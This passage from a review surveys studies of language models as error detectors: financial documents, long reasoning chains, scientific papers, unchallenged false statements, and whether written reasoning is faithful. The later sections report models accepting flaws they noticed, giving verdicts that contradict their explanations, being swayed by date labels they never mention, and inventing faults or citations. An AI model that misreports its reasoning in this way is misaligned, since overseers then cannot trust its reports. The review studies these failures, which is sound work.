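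Web search generally improved the results more than reasoning did, much as facts from Wikipedia had in *HaluEval*. Search helped weak models most, but they could still trail the best models without it. Search results are sometimes incomplete or irrelevant, and the detector has to pick out the ones that matter.

Knowledge probably explains much of the difference between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are both recent reasoning models, but Gemini scored about 84% on the Chinese passages and GPT-5.4 scored 63%. Across the study's 14 models, those that made fewer factual mistakes in their own writing were also better at locating inserted errors in Chinese (correlation 0.83).

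All these errors were inserted, but the ranking of models seems to hold for natural errors too. The models' accuracy on the test correlated with their accuracy on 400 passages with natural hallucinations, at 0.87 in Chinese and 0.95 in English.

### Long documents

All the models in the FinED-Bench study did worse on long documents. They scored highest on the shortest kinds, research reports on shares and industries, with a best F1 of 58% to 60%. No model scored above 17%, 15% and 10% respectively on the longest kinds, which were company bylaws, listing prospectuses and bond prospectuses. The scores for the longest kinds are rough, because the set of very long documents has only 24 texts and 83 errors.

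These documents differ in their errors as well as their length. He et al. inserted many wrong dates, units and sums into research reports, and more conflicting clauses and wrong legal references into contracts. Even in documents of the same length, a wrong date is easier to find than a conflict between two clauses. The study doesn't separate the effects of error type and length, so it's unclear how much of the decline comes from length.

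Reasoning helped with every kind of document for which the study gives separate results.

| Document type, Qwen3-14B | F1, reasoning off | F1, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Share research reports | 31% | 51% |
| Industry research reports | 31% | 50% |
| Tender announcements | 25% | 40% |
| Insurance contracts | 15% | 28% |
| Regulatory documents | 8% | 12% |
| Legal documents | 10% | 29% |

In most rows, F1 rose by 60% to 90% of its starting value, and for legal documents it almost tripled. Scores are higher for short documents, and the gain in points is usually larger, but reasoning also helps with longer ones.

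The gain from reasoning also depended on where the error was. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 9% to 23% for errors at the beginning of a document and from 17% to 21% for those at the end, but only from 12% to 13% for those in the middle. Splitting a document would leave less text in the middle, but the detector could no longer compare distant passages.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* also includes records of AI agents' plans, their calls to software tools and the results. The best models did worse on these records than on the encyclopedia passages. The highest accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. In Chinese, several models scored almost exactly 50%, no better than guessing. The evidence for each error is in the record itself, but it is harder to use because it is spread over a long text. The detector has to keep track of many steps and notice, for example,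 that the agent reported an ID number of 8 when the database had returned 5.

### Long reasoning as the text to check

A reasoning model's output is a long text that can contain errors. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests error detection on 1,236 solutions by early reasoning models to problems in math, programming, science and general reasoning. People divided each solution into sections, about 16 on average, and marked the wrong ones. The detector had to list all the wrong sections. F1 in this table is an average over solutions, so it can't be calculated directly from the other two columns.

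| Detector | Reasoning model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | no | 57% | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 50% | 35% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 32% | 28% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 29% | 33% | 28% |
| o1-preview | yes | 28% | 31% | 27% |
| o1-mini | yes | 23% | 23% | 20% |

The reasoning models had no advantage here. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model. R1 was more precise but found fewer errors, so its F1 was only 1 point higher. Being good at solving problems evidently didn't make these early models good at checking solutions. Later models have done better on related tasks, including o3 on *BIG-Bench Mistake* and GPT-5.2 on mathematical proofs, but those tests use shorter texts or require only a judgment of the whole text.

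DeepSeek-R1 also scored 36% lower when it checked its own solutions than when it checked those of other models. This fits the finding that a model often repeats its mistakes, and it is a reason to use a different model as the detector.

Calculation errors were the easiest for most detectors, and flawed strategies were the hardest. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on flawed strategies. In financial documents, by contrast, calculation errors were among the hardest to detect. Financial reports usually give only the result of a calculation, whereas a worked solution includes the steps, so the detector only has to repeat them. Detection was also noticeably worse on solutions of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those under 3,000.

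### Errors in scientific papers

*FLAWS*, by Xi and colleagues, tests whether models can find inserted errors that undermine a paper's central claims. It combines most of these difficulties, because the papers are long and technical and finding the error usually requires understanding the argument. Each model read 713 papers as PDFs, each containing one inserted error, and could return up to ten excerpts, with the most serious error first.

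| Model | Error in first excerpt | In first three | In first ten | Typical number of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Much of GPT-5's lead comes from listing more excerpts. It is 19 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro when all ten excerpts count, but less than 4 points ahead when only the first three count. Someone with time to check only a few flags per paper would therefore notice little difference between the two models.

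The low scores reflect how the team selected the errors more than how many errors these models miss in practice. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote errors, and the team removed those that the same model judged too easy or could then find. When GPT-5 searched for the errors, it had the paper's source text and had been told that one of the claims was broken. It found 53% of the errors remaining at that point. Only 5% of the errors GPT-5 wrote were left after all the filtering, and the final test uses just one of these per paper. Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5 checker caught 60% of planted mistakes that had not been filtered in this way.

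GPT-5 found 31% of its own surviving errors in the final test, although it had missed every one during selection. The final test allowed ten excerpts and scored them more generously, so it didn't simply repeat the selection. But the result suggests that a single pass misses errors the same model can find on another attempt.

### False statements the model was not asked to check

In all these tests, the prompt asks for errors. People more often give a model a text for another purpose and may expect it to mention anything wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) measured how often models do this. It put false statements from exam questions in five languages into two kinds of request. One asked directly whether the statement was true. The other came from a student who wanted search terms on the topic, or a professor who wanted papers about it, and mentioned the false statement in passing.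 The seven models included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When the user asked for search terms or papers, the models objected to the false statement in 65.3% of responses, less often than when the user asked for a check. They also objected less to a statement that the student had supposedly read in a textbook than to one from a friend. So a model can fail to report an error that it would have recognized if asked.

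Many of the objections were also hard to notice. Responses averaged 47 lines, only two or three of which contained an objection, and 29% of responses mixed objections with agreement. In an experiment with 300 people, participants rated false statements before and after reading a response. English-speaking participants afterwards rated the statement inaccurate only 47% of the time even when the response said outright that it was wrong, and 29% of the time when the objection was indirect.

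The two Qwen 3.5 models were among the least affected by the kind of request. Their reasoning contained the word "wait" more than 95% of the time, compared with 3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The word often introduces a second look. The models differ in many other ways, so *Pushback in a Haystack* also tested the effect directly by making models begin their responses with "Wait a minute". This made the models object to more false statements, and in English some did so as often as when the user had asked for a check. Some also objected to more true statements, so part of the gain came from a lower threshold for objecting. A separate request to check the text is simpler, and it keeps the errors from being overlooked in a long answer about something else.

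## Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

A detector's written reasoning can improve its verdict, but people and other programs also use that reasoning as evidence that the verdict is right. If a detector flags the growth rate in the revenue document and writes "24 / 400 is 6%, not 8%", a reader can confirm the error in seconds. But a page of careful-looking checks may persuade the reader not to check a faulty report that the detector has passed.

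### Noticing a flaw and accepting it anyway

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each. A program made 2,678 of the false versions by deleting a phrase, such as "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter, and the other 1,940 by replacing words with related but wrong ones. The prompt asked whether the definition was correct and told the model to answer "True" or "False" and explain its reasoning. In the table, d′ is calculated from the published rates for both kinds of false definition together.

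| Model | Recall, phrase deleted | Recall, words replaced | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 48.4% | 83.2% | 25.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 93.9% | 99.0% | 66.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 94.4% | 98.7% | 83.7% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 91.6% | 98.3% | 62.2% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano, no reasoning | 87.2% | 96.0% | 67.1% | 0.8 |
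| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 89.6% | 95.5% | 77.8% | 0.6 |

Opus missed half the deletions. The other models caught more, but partly because they rejected most definitions, accepting only 16% to 38% of the correct ones, compared with 75% for Opus. Reasoning hardly changed how many false definitions GPT-5.2 caught, but it reduced the model's false alarms by about a fifth.

The researchers read the explanations for 50 of Opus's misses. In 62% of them, Opus had engaged with the flaw but still accepted the definition. For example, a false definition of demand paging, a way of managing computer memory, had lost the detail of where the data goes. Opus supplied the missing detail, writing that the data moves "into main memory", and answered "True". GPT-5.2 with reasoning did the same with a definition of standby redundancy. Models that know a subject well can fill a gap without reporting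 it, much as some models supplied missing steps in mathematical proofs.

If Opus had rejected every definition whose flaw it noticed, its overall recall would have risen from 63% to about 86%. Its false positive rate would probably have risen too, but nobody counted how often Opus mentioned a harmless gap in a correct definition.

Some of these acceptances are defensible, because a definition with a missing detail may be incomplete rather than false, and the prompt didn't specify which standard to apply. The printed prompt also has a slot for the definition but none for the term. If the models never saw the term, they often couldn't have known which details the definition needed, which might explain some of the missed deletions and false alarms.

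A program that reads only a detector's "True" or "False" verdict misses any warning in its explanation. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), GPT-5-mini sometimes gave verdicts that contradicted its explanations. In one case it reasoned that a grader had wrongly reported an error in a correct draft, then returned a verdict that sided with the grader. In another it rejected a correct criticism in its explanation but endorsed it in its verdict. The study didn't measure how often this happens. A simple precaution is to have the detector list its reservations in a separate field, so that someone can review the items it passed despite them.

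### When the writer's reasoning hides the signs of an error

Reasoning can also cause trouble when it comes from the model that writes the answer, not from the detector. Some detection methods don't examine the content of an answer directly. They look for signs that the model was unsure when it wrote it:

- **Consistency** methods, such as SelfCheckGPT, check whether repeated answers agree.
- **Internal signals** include how probable the model found its own words, and patterns in its activations.
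- **Self-rating** means asking the model how certain it is.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested eight such methods on answers written with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one of their examples, a model is asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun and wrongly answers "during the summer". Without reasoning, an unsure model may give several answers some probability. Once it has written a plausible argument for summer, it gives "summer" a high probability because that word follows from the argument, even though the argument is wrong.

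*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that when a model reasons before giving a verdict, it decides during the reasoning and the verdict only repeats that decision. The probability of a detector's verdict then measures how well the verdict follows from the reasoning, not how likely it is to be right.

Cheng and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using three prompts that elicit reasoning. AUROC fell in 440 settings. They report 768 settings in total, but that count includes 96 for self-rating, and their tables have results for only 54 of those. The real share therefore seems to be 440 of 726, or 61%. About half would fall by chance if reasoning made no difference, so the overall effect is modest, but it varies a lot by method. Self-rating got worse in 78% of settings and word probability in 67%. Among the methods that compare repeated answers, one that measures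 how much the answers vary got worse in 50% of settings, and a version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for contradictions got worse in 58%.

The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Method | HaluEval | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| Word probability | 0.66 → 0.68 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.76 → 0.70 |
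| Variety of answers | 0.61 → 0.64 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradictions | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.78 |

A justification can easily mislead a model that is rating its own answer. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model gave a wrong answer and added that it was based on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". The model's stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still gave some sign of the error, since 3 of 15 answers named the right film.

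Reasoning also makes answers more accurate, which can matter more than the loss in detection. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 9.5% to 2.3%, while the AUROC of its answer probabilities fell from 0.86 to 0.77. Without reasoning, a detector would have to catch three-quarters of the errors to reach the same 2.3%. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, wrong answers fell only from 70% to 65%, and self-rating became much less useful.

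Reasoning may also remove the errors that are easiest to detect and leave the harder ones, which could explain some of the drop in AUROC.

A detector can still use reasoning. If it compares an answer with its source, it doesn't use the writer's confidence, so this problem doesn't affect it directly. Without a source, sampling several answers would work better than asking the model how sure it is.

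### How people read flawed reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether readers notice errors in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 US crowdworkers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was clean. In the rest, the team had removed a key step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

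| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 60% of participants missed the omissions. People who missed an error of any kind gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 from people who had read reasoning without errors. Those who noticed the error gave an average of 1.99. This comparison can't show that missing the error caused the trust, because people who trust a system may also read it less critically.

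Readers also seem to have judged the reasoning by its conclusion. When the verdict matched the benchmark's label, 55% reported a contradiction and 4% reported an error in clean reasoning, compared with 82% and 27% when it didn't match. Disagreeing with the verdict made people more willing to report errors of any kind, but not better at telling flawed reasoning from clean. The 27% may include fair objections, since reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict could have a flaw that the checks missed.

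The team also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when it used words like "might" and "possibly", and in 40.5% when it used words like "definitely" and "clearly". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. They describe these figures as averages over the three error types, but the reporting rates for those types average 58%, so the figures seem to include reasoning without errors too. A confident tone may simply have made participants less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any.

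Moral judgments about pictures are an unusual test of error detection. Readers have their own opinions about the answer, and some may have thought an omitted step was too obvious to mention. Someone checking a flagged sum in a financial report has much less room for interpretation, so I expect the results to apply better to long explanations of why a text is acceptable than to short calculations.

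### What to tell a model that checks reasoning

Models had the same trouble with omissions. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected 70% to 94% of the contradictions in the same material but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. Repeating the check helped little. In a separate test with five calls per item, at least one call found the omission for only 42% of the items, so a majority vote would have missed most of the omissions.

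Changing the prompt made a much bigger difference. Park and colleagues compared three prompts, apparently with GPT-5.2, the judge they used elsewhere in the study. The first was generic and asked whether there was a factual or logical error. The second defined omissions, contradictions and hallucinations and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the model to check whether a premise needed for the verdict was missing.

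| Prompt | False positive rate | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Error types defined | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the error types raised the detection of omissions by 48 points with no extra false alarms, a clear gain in discrimination (d′ for omissions rose from about 0.3 to 1.6). Focusing the prompt on omissions raised detection by another 11 points, but it also raised the false positive rate from 20% to 50%, and d′ fell to 1.3. If one explanation in ten omitted a step and the rest had no errors, the focused prompt would produce about 25 more false alarms for each additional omission it caught. The model also became worse at finding the other two types of error, perhaps because it was looking for omissions everywhere.

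As with the radiology checklists, the definitions matched the errors in the test, so a general list would probably give a gain of less than 48 points. But a short set of definitions is easy to add, and it worked better in this test than a forceful instruction to look for one kind of error.

### Does the reasoning show how the model reached its verdict?

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as reasoning in which information from the prompt affects the answer through the written steps. In unfaithful reasoning, something in the prompt can affect the answer directly while the steps give a different justification.

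One way to test this is to add irrelevant information and see whether it changes the verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025. Swapping the labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did by 71 points on creative writing. Neither model mentioned the dates in any of its explanations. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier version of the test with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar results.

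Preferring a recent answer to a factual question is sometimes reasonable, but a reader of the explanations would never learn that the date mattered. Qwen3-235B did mention the dates in 57% of its explanations of factual answers, but its choices still changed by 32 points. A note saying that an expert had already approved the report could affect an error detector in a similar way.

However, the models in this study were fairly old, and they gave each choice before the reason for it. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting explanations written after a choice, but weaker evidence about reasoning written before it.

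Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters base their verdicts on evidence. The models compared pairs of summaries, mostly two versions with the same content, with false labels for the kind of system that had written each one. When the researchers revealed the true labels, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Telling the models to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference. In a third setup, the models had to write notes with quotations before giving any verdict, and could then use only those notes to score the summaries. With this setup, they changed between 5% and 22% of their verdicts.

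Collecting quotations before the verdict seems a sensible precaution for a detector too, but the study doesn't show that it improves accuracy. When two summaries have the same content, a model that always calls them equal never changes its verdict, and the version with locked notes called most pairs equal when given no labels. The printed prompt with the four criteria also puts the verdict before the explanation, so that prompt may not have tested reasoning before the verdict.

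Researchers disagree about what counts as unfaithful reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint placed in the prompt. Mentioning a hint also doesn't show that the model relied on it, since the model may mention it only to reject it. Researchers often use another model to judge whether the reasoning discloses the hint's influence, but that model can be wrong. Compared with human labels, gpt-oss-20b had a precision of only 36% at this task, and GPT-4o had 80%.

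Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured without hints how much each reasoning step affected the answers of small Qwen3 models on math problems. At each step of a solution, they had the model continue 50 times and counted how often it reached the original answer. In one solution, two steps both suggested that there might be an error to check. The first had no effect, but the second led the model to a sign error and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Readers could not have told from the wording alone which step mattered, and other models that read the solutions identified the important steps only moderately well.

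On the hardest problems, though, nearly every solution contained at least one step that clearly changed the outcome. Fewer solutions to easy problems had such a step. Error detection may follow the same pattern, with the written reasoning affecting the verdict more when a check needs several calculations than when the model recognizes a false fact at once. Nobody has yet measured this.

A right answer doesn't guarantee right reasoning either. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a correct final answer but an error in the reasoning. In one, the model correctly said which way a violin's resonance frequency changes, but it had reasoned about amplitude instead of frequency. But only two of the 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. In the others, the error didn't undermine the conclusion, often because the model corrected it later.

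### Reasons that a reader can check

Written reasoning can be useful even if it isn't faithful. A reader can check whether the growth rate is wrong by repeating the division, without knowing how the detector reached its answer. If the detector flags the shop closures because "revenue should have fallen", the reader can see that this isn't a contradiction and dismiss the flag. Without a reason, the reader would have to check the sentence from scratch.

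The software definitions suggest that many false alarms would fail such a check. Ejaz and colleagues read 50 of each model's explanations for rejecting correct definitions. For five of the six models or settings, 86% to 98% of these explanations contained a misreading or an invented fault. An expert could often dismiss them quickly, but a beginner might believe them. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 62% of the wrong rejections rested on accurate criticism but too strict a standard. These take longer to dismiss because the reader has to decide whether the missing detail matters.

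In the user study *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people verified answers that a model had taken from a document. They worked faster with explanations written by a model than with only the document, but they also relied more on the answers and missed more of the wrong ones. Showing relevant passages from the document was a better compromise between speed and accuracy for simple checks, and sending people to the whole document may be more accurate for complex ones. This fits earlier research reviewed in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), in which explanations made people agree with AI answers more often whether or not the answers were right.

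*Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people opened source links in earlier studies of AI-assisted search, so the detector's output should include the source passage as well as a link. Software should copy the passage directly, because the model could invent it, as GPT-5 invented legal citations. Kamoi and colleagues found that error detectors' explanations are unreliable, so a reviewer should check the quoted passage or the calculation rather than how convincing the explanation sounds.

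Readers can catch false alarms much more easily than missed errors, because a flag points to one sentence they can check. When the detector passes a document, they have no particular sentence to check, and a long account of what it supposedly verified may only discourage them from reading the document themselves. It is more useful to have someone check a random sample of passed documents without seeing the detector's reasoning.
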